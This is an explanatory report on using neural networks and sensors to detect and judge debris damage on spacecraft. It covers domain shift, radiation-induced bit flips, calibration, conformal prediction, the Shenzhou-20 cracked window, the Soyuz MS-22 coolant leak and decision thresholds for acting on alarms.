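Ulmer, Klüpfel and colleagues (2024), in *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap*, used SPEED+ to test three box detectors, the design most relevant to damage, but the detectors only had to draw a box around the whole satellite. Without augmentation, two scored 0 out of 100 on the laboratory images and the third, YOLO-v7, scored about 15. The best augmentations raised YOLO-v7's score to 93.2. But the team trained more than 400 networks and chose the augmentations by their scores on those same images, so YOLO-v7 would probably score lower on a new set.

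### Defects in changed light

The closest evidence on defects comes from factory inspection. *SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore, the anomaly detector that compares image patches with stored normal ones, had an AUROC of 99.1% on a standard set of factory products but 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft-engine blades with changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so lighting and viewpoint account for only part of the drop. *NFAD* (2026) lists the blade defects as ablation, breakdown, fracture and groove, which resemble debris damage at least in being physical damage to hard surfaces.

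A factory dataset called MVTec AD 2 isolates the effect of lighting better because it contains photographs of the same objects under several lighting setups. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found that under changed lighting, one version of a detector scored only 1.7 points lower at separating normal from defective images, but 9.3 points lower at locating the defects. The test used few images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a detector can apparently keep flagging the right images while marking the wrong places in them. *SuperAD* (2025) reported that another detector lost 51.1% of its localisation score under mixed lighting. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) found that replacing only the background behind factory products lowered detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 points.

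On a spacecraft, each cause of failure should leave a fairly typical pattern in the output:

| Cause | What the detector gets wrong | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of a shadow | Marks a long, thin crack | The "crack" moves as the Sun's direction changes |
| Glare | Misses a hole | Saturated pixels cover the area |
| Harmless ageing | Marks new damage across a surface | Similar surfaces change together, without pits or rims |
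| Outdated reference image | Marks an old crater or moved equipment as new | The feature appears in pictures taken after the reference |
| Misaligned images | Marks the edges of cables, rivets and panels | The marks come in light and dark pairs, offset in the same direction |
| Image compression | Marks false edges or misses small craters | False edges follow a regular grid of blocks |
| Dirt on the lens | Marks a soft, dark spot | The spot stays in the same part of the frame when the camera turns |
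| Radiation damage to the camera | Marks tiny bright points | The same pixels stay bright with the shutter closed |

An analyst can check a false mark, but glare and compression can remove a real crater from the picture and leave the output looking normal. Testers can measure these losses by photographing panels with known craters, then adding glare or compression in steps until the detector starts to miss them.

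### When radiation changes the network

A network can also fail on an image like those it was trained on if its computer makes an error. A high-energy particle passing through a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect of this bit flip depends on which bit changes. Suppose a network stores a weight as the 8-bit whole number 5, or 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes it to 4, which will rarely matter. Flipping the first bit, which usually carries the sign, changes it to −123. In the common 32-bit format for decimals, one flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

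A bit flip in a weight affects every image until the computer reloads a clean copy, while a flip in an activation, a number the network calculates as it processes an image, affects only the current image. Many flips make no difference to the result. Some crash the program, and others cause silent data corruption, in which the output changes without any warning.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues fired neutrons at graphics processors running YOLO and other networks (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Up to 61% of the output errors were critical, meaning that they changed what the network detected or how it classified an object. Error-correcting memory could cut the overall error rate tenfold, but it did not reduce the critical errors, because some arise in parts of the processor that it does not protect.

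The team also simulated faults in software. For YOLOv3, simulations that flipped single bits underestimated the rate of wrong detections measured in the beam by a factor of 8.66. Simulations came much closer to the measured rate when they included faults in control circuits, where one particle can disturb a circuit that serves 32 parallel calculations. The beam imitated neutrons in the atmosphere, so its error rates don't apply directly to orbit, where protons and heavier nuclei cause many of the faults. But the results are a good reason to distrust a safety claim based only on single-bit simulations.

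Simulation remains useful because a beam test shows only the final error, not how it arose. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) reports injecting 16 errors into each run of a YOLO network. About 70% of the outputs changed, yet mAP fell by only 8.95%. Most of the changes were apparently too small to affect whether a detection counted as correct.

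Designers can combine several protections:

- Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. The usual version corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, so a particle that flips a cluster of bits can defeat it.
- Triple redundancy runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority result. It can protect calculations as well as memory, but costs more than three times the chip area and power.
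- Range checks limit activations to values seen in normal operation. They would catch 10³⁸ but miss a wrong value that looks plausible.
- Fault-aware training adds simulated faults during training so that the network depends less on any single number. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) applies this to several flips at once.

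*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) adds a repair step that needs no spare copy of the weights. Training pushes each row of weights towards a pattern made from a few smooth waves, so a badly corrupted weight stands out and the software can estimate its value from the others in the row. In simulations, this let a network run about twice as long between reloads before its error grew by 5%, compared with 1.62 times as long for error-correcting memory. These networks predicted numbers from data, so the method still needs testing on image detectors.

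Moving a network to a spacecraft's computer can reduce its accuracy even without radiation. In *Evaluation of Resource-Efficient Crater Detectors on Embedded Systems*, Vellas, Psomas and colleagues (2024) trained YOLO networks to find craters on Mars. Their largest YOLOv8 network scored 82.5 on an ordinary processor, 78.5 on a small Google chip that uses 8-bit numbers, and 62.6 on an AMD chip that also required changes to the network's design. Retraining after those changes might recover some of the loss. The relevant scores are therefore those of the final version on the flight computer.

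### How a network can be confidently wrong

A damage network can give a score near 1 to an image unlike any in its training set. A typical network must classify every image as "damage" or "no damage", with no option for "neither". Suppose it gives a crater a z of 3, which the earlier formula converts to a score of 0.95. The black shadow behind a bolt in harsh sunlight might have twice the contrast of any crater in training. If that doubles z to 6, the harmless shadow gets a score of 0.998, higher than the crater's.

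Low confidence does catch many errors. When a smaller network by Church and Nikolian got the satellite's orientation badly wrong, its median confidence was about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 for correct answers. Discarding the least confident 2% of images removed roughly 34 of its 42 worst errors. Removing all 42 required discarding 10% of the images.

Calibration adjusts the network's scores to better match how often its detections are real. The team runs the network on labelled images not used in training, groups the detections by score, and counts how many in each group are real. If 164 of 200 marks with scores near 0.95 are real, the score should have been about 0.82. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides each mark's z, the raw output that is converted into a score, by a number T chosen to minimise the loss on these images. With T = 2, a z of 3 becomes 1.5 and the score falls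 from 0.95 to 0.82. The marks stay in the same order, so this correction cannot help when the network scores a crater below a shadow.

Temperature scaling does not strictly guarantee accurate confidence scores. At best, the scores are right on average for images like those in the calibration set. They can become wrong again under new lighting, or if damage is much rarer in service than in that set.

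Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image is familiar enough for the network to judge. One method adapts PatchCore, storing patches from all the training images instead of only normal ones:

1. For a separate set of familiar images, measure the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one.
2. Set a limit that 99% of these familiar patches pass.
3. In service, withhold the network's answer for any patch beyond the limit and send the picture to an analyst.

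If conditions stay the same, this limits unnecessary rejections to about 1% of patches, but it does not guarantee that the check will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones. A shadow can look enough like a training crater to pass. The check may also reject a large, ragged hole because it is unlike anything in the training set, so a rejected patch must never count as undamaged.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

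Conformal prediction does offer a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a damage detector, the calculation can go like this:

1. Collect 99 labelled calibration images that the network did not train on.
2. For each image, calculate 1 minus the score for the correct answer. A damaged panel with a damage score of 0.8 gets 0.2, and an undamaged panel with the same score gets 0.8. Higher values mean worse mistakes.
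3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the limit. In general, with n images and an allowed error rate of α, take the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, keep every answer whose value is no higher than the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.7. A new image with a damage score of 0.9 gets a value of 0.1 for "damage" and 0.9 for "no damage", which is over the limit, so the set contains only "damage". With a damage score of 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, both under the limit, so the set contains both answers. The result is then undecided, and an analyst should look at the image.

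The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that all 100 images are equally probable in any order. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, although a poor network will often return both answers.

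The 90% is an average over all images. If only one image in 100 shows damage, the method could leave "damage" out of the set for every damaged panel and still be right 99% of the time. A team can fix this by setting a separate limit for "damage" using only damaged calibration images. With 19 such images, the method can guarantee that the set includes "damage" for 95% of damaged panels. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 images, each of a different crater.

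Distribution shift removes the guarantee because it breaks exchangeability. Suppose the team calibrated the detector on laboratory craters and the limit for "damage" is 0.7, so the set includes "damage" whenever the damage score is at least 0.3. In orbit, glare lowers the scores of half of the real craters below 0.3, so the method leaves "damage" out for half of the damaged panels. The limit and the promised 90% stay the same, and the calculation doesn't reveal the change because the limit comes entirely from the laboratory images.

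Giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones can sometimes correct for a known shift, but not if the calibration set contains no images with similar glare. Recalibrating with labelled images from the spacecraft itself is more dependable, but it requires analysts to keep examining the spacecraft's surfaces, including areas where the detector found nothing.

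## Judging whether a detected mark is dangerous

Even when a detection is correct and its score is well calibrated, engineers still have to determine whether the mark is damage, whether it is new, what caused it, and whether it threatens something the spacecraft has to do. A crater may be years old, and even a new one may be harmless. Close-ups, earlier pictures and impact tests help engineers determine what a mark is, when it appeared and what made it. To judge the danger, they also need to know what lies beneath the mark and what loads that part must still withstand, which a picture of the surface doesn't show.

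### Why size is a poor guide

The size of a mark can be a poor guide to its danger, as damage on the International Space Station shows. One impact on a solar array made a hole only 7 mm wide, but it cut a diode and led to a burn nearly 40 cm long. Hyde and colleagues report that a whole string of 400 cells then failed. The largest impact damage they describe on the station's radiators measures 13 by 10 cm and exposed the coolant channels, but none of them broke. The designers had placed the channels in the middle of the panel, whereas earlier radiators commonly had them right behind the outer sheet.

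A much smaller impact did more harm than either. A particle cut seven of the 21 steel strands in a guidewire on another solar array. When the crew of the Shuttle mission STS-120 unfolded that array in its new position, the wire snagged and the array tore in two places. Spacewalkers had to remove the wire and reinforce the array. Melted metal on the cut strands later confirmed the impact. An image taken beforehand would have shown, at best, a slightly frayed wire.

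The danger of a mark can depend on how people use the damaged part. Craters on handrails do not harm the handrails, but they can cut astronauts' gloves, and one such cut ended a spacewalk early during STS-118. NASA then reinforced the gloves and used a clamp to cover craters on frequently used handrails, such as those near the airlock.

A small hole in a battery could be far more serious. 姜, 郑 and colleagues (2026) analyze this risk for satellites in high orbit in *高速空间碎片撞击GEO航天器锂离子蓄电池风险分析与试验验证设想*. They warn that a particle could pierce a lithium-ion cell's casing and short-circuit the cell, which could then overheat uncontrollably or catch fire.

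### The cracked window of Shenzhou-20

The best-documented recent case began on 4 November 2025, the day before three astronauts were due to leave China's Tiangong space station. Their commander, Chen Dong, was checking their return capsule, Shenzhou-20, when he saw a small triangle on a window. David (2026), in *'Some of the cracks had penetrated through'*, recounts that Chen first wondered whether a leaf had stuck to the outside, then realised there could be no leaves in space.

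The crew could not identify the mark by eye. They told Chinese state television, in an interview reported in HK01's *神舟二十號乘組談舷窗破裂 肉眼見裂紋*, that the thick glass bent and reflected the light, so the mark looked different from each angle. Wang Jie, the flight engineer, thought there were cracks on both the outer and inner sides but could not tell whether they met. Chen said the mark might have been harder to judge if it had been dark outside.

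The astronauts photographed the window with a tablet and a phone, then examined it with a pen-shaped 40x microscope that crews use to check spacesuits for damage. The microscope showed several long cracks and a shorter one, and some of them had gone through the glass.

The window has three panes: two inner ones that hold in the cabin air, and an outer one that protects them and forms part of the heat shield. Chen judged from what he could see that the cracks had penetrated only the outer pane and that the crew could safely stay in orbit, according to CCTV+'s *China-Shenzhou-20 Crew/Experience* (2026). Returning to Earth was riskier because temperatures during reentry can exceed 1,000 °C.

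Controllers used cameras on the station's robotic arm to photograph the window from outside. Engineers on the ground then ran simulations and tests, and two research institutions ran wind-tunnel tests as an independent check. In the worst case, according to Newsgd's *Shenzhou-20 spaceship to make uncrewed return to Earth*, the cracks could spread until the outer pane came off. The pressure panes behind it could then fail, letting the cabin air out and high-speed gas in.

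Shenzhou-20's chief designer, Jia Shijin, thought that a piece of debris less than 1 mm across had caused a crack more than 1 cm long in the window. Baptista reports for Reuters that the engineers could not examine the glass directly in orbit, so they based their decision on the worst case. By 8 November they had declared the capsule unsafe for a crew, according to Shine's *How China responds to cracks in the window of Shenzhou-20*. The astronauts flew home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, which had brought their replacements two weeks earlier.

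This left the three replacements without a safe way home for 11 days, during which they held extra drills for fire, loss of pressure and medical emergencies. Their commander, Zhang Lu, said in a television interview that in an emergency they would have retreated to another module or a sealed-off section (央视新闻, *面对面丨舷窗裂纹、极限出舱 他们直面考验书写中国航天新篇章*, 2026). China keeps a rocket and a capsule at the launch site for such emergencies. It launched the capsule, Shenzhou-22, without a crew on 25 November, 20 days after the cancelled return.

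On 9 December Zhang rode the robotic arm to the damaged window and photographed it. He had seen a leaf-shaped crack from inside, and from outside he also saw fine cracks nearby. The crew later fitted a device inside the capsule to improve the window's seal and heat protection, and Shenzhou-20 landed without a crew on 19 January 2026. *Debris-hit spacecraft returns after 270 days in orbit* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the recovery team found the exterior intact and the contents in good condition.

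The safe landing does not show that the engineers had been too cautious. The window had extra protection by then, and a landing with a one-in-ten chance of disaster would still go well 90% of the time.

A surface detector might have found the crack earlier. The capsule had been in orbit for more than six months, and the particle could have struck at any time since that window was last seen clearly. If the robotic arm had photographed the window every week, change detection might have revealed the damage within a week of the impact and given the engineers more time to prepare. This would have helped little if the particle struck in the last few days before the crack was found. After the discovery, a detector could have searched the surrounding surface for more damage and checked the windows of Shenzhou-21 before the crew moved to it.

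Whether a detector found the mark would have depended on the pictures and its training, because the mark looked different from each angle and was a triangle of fine cracks rather than a round crater. A high score would have confirmed damage but not its depth, which the astronauts could judge only with a microscope. The detector also could not have predicted whether the pane would hold during reentry. Predicting that required simulations and wind tunnel tests, which were done while the crew was safe on the station.

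### The Soyuz coolant leak

Three years earlier, people noticed the damage to Soyuz MS-22 because its cooling system failed. At about 7:45 pm US Eastern time on 14 December 2022, several pressure sensors in the docked capsule's cooling loop gave low readings, according to NASA (2022). Two cosmonauts were preparing for a spacewalk, and viewers of the broadcast saw fluid spraying from the Soyuz. Controllers cancelled the spacewalk, and the leak continued for hours until the coolant was gone.

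Operators then surveyed the outside of the Soyuz with cameras on the station's robotic arm and found a small hole with discoloured metal around it. *Hole spotted in leaky Russian Soyuz spacecraft* quotes NASA as saying the hole could have come from an impact or could be one of the vent holes the manufacturer had put in the radiator. Its size was also uncertain. After a briefing on 22 December, *Hole in leaky Russian Soyuz spacecraft not caused by Geminid meteor* gave the width as roughly 0.8 mm, while SpaceNews reported a hole a few millimetres across in a pipe less than a millimetre wide. The final figure was 2 mm.

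Some Russian officials had quickly blamed the Geminids, a meteor shower that peaks in mid-December. Controllers in Houston and Moscow ruled this out because the hole did not face the shower. On 11 January the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, and NASA announced that a micrometeoroid from another direction had hit the radiator. Ground tests had shown that a particle 1 mm across, travelling at 7 kilometres per second, would make such a hole. The Space Review's *Persistent cooperation on the space station* (2023) quotes Sergei Krikalev of Roscosmos arguing that the particle could not have been debris, because no object with that speed and direction could have stayed in orbit.

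His argument depends heavily on the direction of impact, because debris often strikes the station at 7 kilometres per second or more. The station moves at about 7.7 kilometres per second, so a particle that hit it from behind at a relative speed of 7 would be travelling at 14.7, well above the 10.8 needed to escape the Earth at that altitude. A particle that hit from the side or the front at the same relative speed could easily be debris. The speed is also uncertain, because laboratory guns reach only about 7 kilometres per second and a smaller, faster particle could leave a similar hole. The tests show that an impact could explain the damage, but they cannot identify the particle.

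The rival explanation was a manufacturing fault, which would have been more worrying because the replacement capsule might have had it too. Technicians checked that capsule's radiator repeatedly and found nothing wrong. In February 2023, a Progress cargo ship that was docked at the station also lost its coolant. The Associated Press reported that this second leak raised doubts about the meteoroid explanation, but Roscosmos investigated and again blamed an external impact.

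Seradata's *Comment* gives evidence for both a shared fault and impacts. Soyuz and Progress have essentially the same core design, and two similar leaks within about two months suggest a shared fault, especially since Krikalev had called the first impact extremely unlikely. But pictures of the Soyuz show a crater-like puncture with discoloration typical of an impact. The mark on the Progress was less distinct, though it also looked like a crater. The impact explanation is therefore fairly strong for the Soyuz and weaker for the Progress. Nobody could settle the question by testing the Soyuz radiator for traces of the particle, because the radiator was on a section that burns up before the capsule lands.

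A damage detector could have marked the hole once the arm's cameras were close enough, but the pressure sensors had already revealed the leak. It would not have distinguished an impact from a factory vent without the radiator's drawings or an earlier picture. The decision to replace the capsule did not depend on what the mark was, because the coolant was gone.

### Sensors that register a failure

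The two cases show why engineers need both images and sensor readings. Pressure readings show whether a cooling loop or cabin is leaking, but cabin pressure did not reveal the crack in Shenzhou-20's outer pane. Temperatures respond later than pressures. NASA reported that the Soyuz capsule's temperatures were still within acceptable limits the day after its leak began.

A drop in electric current can reveal damage to a solar array, but the drop may be small. The station's eight US arrays have more than 250,000 cells, so losing a string of 400 cuts one array's current by about 1.3%. Tilting the array nine degrees away from the Sun has roughly the same effect. A controller who measures each string separately could find the fault at once, but one who measures only the array's total current would first have to correct for the Sun's direction. A lasting drop in a single string is good evidence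 of a failure, though not of an impact, because diodes and connections also fail on their own.

Acoustic emission sensors attached to the spacecraft can detect the impact itself by recording the sound waves it sends through the structure. If the waves travel at 5 kilometres per second and reach one sensor a tenth of a millisecond before another, the impact was half a metre nearer to the first. Arrival times at several sensors narrow the location to a small area. The sensors also record the time of the strike.

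Sound may also reveal damage that no outside camera can see. When a particle breaks up on a Whipple shield, a camera can show the hole in the outer sheet but not the pits that the fragments leave in the wall behind it. *Surrogate model-based online quantitative prediction of pitting damage in spacecraft* (2026) describes a network that researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology trained to map those pits. Their software converts the recorded sound into a picture of how strong each frequency was at each moment, and the network uses this picture to draw the map. The training examples came from computer simulations of debris clouds.

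In simulations and laboratory experiments, the network identified the pattern of perforations with 93.3% accuracy. Its maps scored 0.942 for structural similarity to the true damage, where 1 is a perfect match. This is the most useful result so far for judging damage behind a shield, but overall accuracy combines two different errors. Mistaking a pierced wall for an intact one could leave a leak unattended, while the opposite mistake might only lead to an unnecessary inspection. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would be more informative. The network would also have to work despite the noise of pumps, thrusters and docking spacecraft on a real station.

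In an earlier study with a similar aim but much gentler impacts, *Characterization of micrometeoroid and orbital debris impacts on space structures*, Aldrin, Weiss and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect an impact, locate it and grade the damage. They had few real examples, so they mixed simulated and experimental data, and showed that this worked for low-velocity impacts on structures like Whipple shields. A slow projectile does not shatter into a cloud of fragments on the outer sheet, so its sound may differ greatly from that of real debris. The study therefore supports the mixed training method more than any particular grading of debris damage.

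Infrared cameras can find damage because a hole or a loosened layer changes how heat flows, so the damaged area warms and cools at a different rate from its surroundings. *Spacecraft damage infrared detection algorithm for hypervelocity impact* (2022) describes software that groups the pixels of an infrared video by how their temperatures change, builds an image from the groups and separates the damage from noise.

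Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Damage quantitative assessment of spacecraft in a large-size inspection*, stitched such images into a mosaic to cover surfaces too large for one view. They located each damaged area by its centre and judged its severity by its perimeter. The position is valuable, but judging severity by perimeter repeats the mistake of ranking by size. The 13 by 10 cm damaged area on the station's radiator has about 16 times the perimeter of the 7 mm hole in the solar array, yet the radiator's coolant channels survived, while the array lost a diode.

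### From a crater to a decision

Engineers first work out what a particle did below the surface, using equations fitted to laboratory impact tests. NASA uses such equations to calculate how much damage a shield can take before it fails. The same tests help analysts work out what kind of particle made a mark on a spacecraft in orbit. Hyde and colleagues used them to infer that the 5 by 9 mm hole in the Russian module's thermal blanket was made by a particle at least a millimetre across, hitting at an angle.

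A common rule based on impact tests predicts the damage to a single aluminium wall from the depth of the crater that the particle would leave in a very thick block. The particle pierces a wall thinner than 1.8 times that depth. A wall 1.8 to 2.2 times as thick as the depth stops the particle, but fragments can fly off the back. At 2.2 to 3 times, the back may crack or bulge without shedding fragments. A 1 mm aluminium ball at 7 kilometres per second leaves a crater about 1.8 mm deep in a common aluminium alloy. It would therefore pierce a 3 mm wall, could throw fragments off the back of a 3.5 mm wall, and would leave the back of a 6 mm wall undamaged. The craters on the front of the two thicker walls could look much the same.

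If the wall has a hole, the next step is to calculate how fast air would escape. At normal cabin pressure, a smooth 2 mm hole would leak about 0.75 grams of air per second. The pressure would take nearly two days to fall by a tenth in a station with 1,000 cubic metres of air, but only about 17 minutes in a capsule with 6 cubic metres, so the capsule's crew would have far less time to find the hole.

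Other parts need other measurements and limits:

| Component | What engineers need besides the mark's width | When the damage becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure wall | Crater depth, wall thickness, air volume | The wall cannot carry its load, or air escapes too fast |
| Capsule window | Which panes have cracks, and how deep they go | The glass may fail under the pressure and heat of the return |
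| Radiator | Position of the coolant channels, loop pressure | The remaining cooling cannot keep the equipment or crew within their temperature limits |
| Solar array | Position of diodes and wiring, current in each string | A circuit overheats, or too little power remains |
| Handrail | Height and sharpness of the crater's rim | A spacewalker may cut a glove on it |

A detector can supply the mark's position and approximate size. Software could use the position to look up the component in the spacecraft's drawings, and give a small mark over a diode higher priority than a large one on an empty part of a panel. This would be a better first ranking than one based on perimeter, but it would only help engineers decide which marks to examine first, because the drawings do not show how deep a crack goes or whether a damaged part still works.

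The last step is to compare the predicted condition with a limit, which depends on how people intend to use the spacecraft. For Soyuz MS-22, thermal analysis showed that with three people on board and no coolant, the cabin would exceed 40 °C on the way home, with high humidity. Roscosmos therefore ruled out a normal return but kept the capsule available for an emergency, according to NASA's *International Space Station Operations, Soyuz Status Update* (2023). Staying on a burning or leaking station could be more dangerous than spending several hours in that heat.

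Engineers can also reduce the load on a damaged spacecraft. NASA moved astronaut Frank Rubio's seat from the damaged Soyuz to a SpaceX capsule at the station until the replacement Soyuz arrived. In an evacuation, only two people would have used the damaged Soyuz. They would have produced less heat and moisture than three, which would have made the return safer without any repairs.

Both space programmes also used the damaged capsules to test their analysis. NASA and Roscosmos planned to measure temperatures inside the empty Soyuz as it came home, which until then they had only calculated. Chinese engineers wanted Shenzhou-20 back for the same reason, and among the first things the recovery team did after the landing was protect the damaged window so that specialists could examine it.

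## Weighing false alarms against missed damage

Engineers were able to spend days testing the cracked window of Shenzhou-20 because they had only one mark to examine. A detector that searched a whole space station could flag hundreds of marks in one survey, and most of them would be false alarms even if the detector was very accurate. How to respond to each mark depends on how likely it is to be real damage and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed detection would cause.

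### Why most flags are wrong when damage is rare

The base rate is the share of all inspected items that are damaged before anyone knows the inspection results. Together with sensitivity and specificity, it determines precision, the share of flagged items that are truly damaged:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The first product in the formula is the share of all items that are damaged and flagged, and the last part is the share that are undamaged but flagged. When damage is rare, undamaged items so outnumber damaged ones that even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

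Jaeger and colleagues considered a hypothetical network for searching the Stardust foils, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.999, far better than theirs achieved on real craters. They assumed that the ten million images needed to cover the whole collector contained 100 craters. The network would flag nearly all the craters but also about 10,000 blank images, so only about 1% of the flagged images would contain a crater. People would have about 10,000 images to check instead of ten million.

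The same calculation for the space station requires assumed rates, because nobody has published a detector's sensitivity or specificity there. The 12,603 square metres of surface that Hyde and colleagues list would make about 50,000 squares with half-metre sides. Suppose 50 of them have new damage, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. It would correctly flag about 48 squares and falsely flag about 500, so its precision would be just under 9%. The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the squares showed damage.

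Better sensitivity would barely improve precision, which would be only 9% even if the detector found all 50 damaged squares. Raising specificity to 0.999 would cut false alarms to about 50 and raise precision to 49%.

A precision of 9% is workable for ground review. At two minutes per square, an analyst could check all the flagged squares in about 18 hours, whereas searching the whole station at that pace would take nearly 1,700 hours. But a spacecraft that acted automatically on every flag would be responding to a false alarm about ten times in eleven.

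### What a second look adds

One remedy is to photograph each flagged square again and respond only if the detector flags it both times. If a mistake on the first picture doesn't make a mistake on the second more likely, about 45 of the real detections and only five of the false alarms remain, which raises precision to 90%. But this also means missing about five damaged squares instead of two or three.

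Errors on pictures of the same surface are rarely independent, though. A stain that looks like a crater will still look like one a minute later, and so will a shadow until the lighting changes. If half of the false alarms recur this way, about 250 remain alongside the 45 real detections, and precision is only about 15%. Taking more frames would hardly help, because most of the same false alarms would appear in each one.

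Before the survey, the odds that a square is damaged are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95, bringing them to about 1 to 10.5. An independent second flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, raising them to 9 to 1 in favour of damage. If half of the false alarms recur, the second flag multiplies the odds by less than two.

A check confirms a detection more strongly if it changes whatever might have caused a mistake. A picture taken with the Sun in a different position can rule out a shadow, and an older picture of the same surface can rule out an old stain. A second network trained on the same images is weaker confirmation, because it probably makes some of the same mistakes. A pressure drop in the radiator behind the mark would be much better evidence, since stains and shadows don't affect the pressure. But steady pressure would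 not rule out damage, because a crater may not have reached the coolant.

### When to act at once

Let p be the probability that a flagged mark is dangerous damage. Two costs matter:

- C_false is what the operator loses by acting when there is no dangerous damage, including interrupted work, fuel, and any new risk that the response creates.
- C_miss is the extra harm from failing to act when the damage is dangerous, compared with acting in time.

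Acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is a 1% probability of damage if a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and 50% if the two would do equal harm. The operator rarely knows exactly how much harm either error would do, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between them, and a rough ratio is often enough.

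After one flag from the station detector, the probability of damage is 8.7%. If all damage were dangerous, acting would make sense whenever a miss did more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. But many impacts are harmless. If only one new mark in 20 were dangerous, the probability of dangerous damage would fall to 0.43%, and a miss would have to do about 230 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify acting.

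The network's score cannot simply replace p in this rule. Suppose engineers calibrated the scores on images, half of which showed damage. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of damage. On the station, where one square in 1,000 is damaged, the same score means odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of 1.9%. Software that treated the score as a probability would overestimate the chance of damage fifty-fold.

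### What waiting is worth

Acting at once and doing nothing are not the only options, because the spacecraft can often wait for ground review. Let q be the chance that the harm occurs during the delay, if the damage is dangerous. Assume for simplicity that the review costs almost nothing, always reaches the right answer, and leads to an effective response if the harm has not yet happened. Waiting then costs p × q × C_miss on average, and the threshold for acting at once becomes:

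p > C_false ÷ (C_false + q × C_miss)

Take a false alarm that costs 10 units, a miss that costs 1,000, and a p of 8.7%. Review takes two hours. One possible problem is a slowly worsening crack that would cause harm after 2,000 hours on average, and the other is a fast leak that would do so after one hour on average. If the harm is equally likely to begin at any moment, q is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the delay and T is the average time to harm. That gives 0.1% for the crack and 86% for the leak. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the speed of the problem matters:

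| Average cost | Act at once | Wait two hours for review | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow crack | 9.1 | 0.1 | 87 |
| Fast leak | 9.1 | 75 | 87 |

The two-option rule would recommend immediate action in both cases, because 8.7% is well above its 1% threshold. If waiting is also an option, the threshold for immediate action rises to 91% for the crack but stays at about 1% for the leak. Waiting for review is worthwhile only if the review finishes within about seven minutes for the leak or nine days for the crack. Waiting would still be the better choice for the crack even if the spacecraft first lost radio contact for a full day.

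A real crack's failure rate varies over time. The crack may be stable for weeks and then break under a sudden load, so engineers have to recalculate q before a docking, an engine burn or a return to Earth. For Shenzhou-20, waiting added little risk while the capsule was docked, because the main danger was in reentry.

### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

A false alarm on the International Space Station shows the disruption that a justified response to a wrong signal can cause, although it involved neither debris nor a neural network. Heat exchangers on the station transfer heat from water loops inside the modules to external cooling loops containing ammonia. If an exchanger leaked, toxic ammonia could enter the water and then the cabin.

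On 14 January 2015, an alarm warned of an ammonia leak in the Node 2 module. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* recounts that onboard software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew went to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and shut the hatch behind them.

The alarm came when the measured water level in an expansion tank suddenly jumped by 15% to about 55%. Ammonia leaking into the water would raise that level. Other readings then seemed to support the alarm. Pressure in the water loop rose, by about 5 kilopascals according to NASASpaceflight's *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (2015). A NASA statement in SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* describes a later rise in cabin pressure, which could also have meant a leak.

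But the details did not fit a leak. Ungar, Rankin and colleagues explain in *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (2015) that only a large leak could raise the tank's level so suddenly, and a large leak would have filled the tank completely, because the ammonia was at a much higher pressure than the water. A real change in the level would also have changed the loop's pressure at the same time, but the pressure had not changed. Checking the pressure was more useful than taking another reading of the tank level, because a real leak would have changed both.

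NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) traced the alarm to a false reading from one of the computers that relay data between the station's equipment and its main computers. Controllers switched the computer off and on again, and the readings returned to normal. According to NASA (2018), nobody had known this kind of failure was possible. The daily report says the alarm came at 3:58 am US Central time and the crew, wearing masks, returned to test the air at about 2:06 pm, just over ten hours later. The flight directors' account puts the alarm at 2:49 am and the time until the crew's return at nine hours.

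Restoring the equipment took much longer. Controllers had shut down one of the two external cooling loops and equipment in four modules, and the crew lost the day's planned work. Two days after the alarm, NASA reported that half of the power loads in three modules were still off. The response also caused a new fault. NASA reported that, with the cooling loop in an unusual state, a counter in another computer climbed until it produced an error about nine hours later. Controllers restarted the computer, but the counter climbed again until they found a command to reset it.

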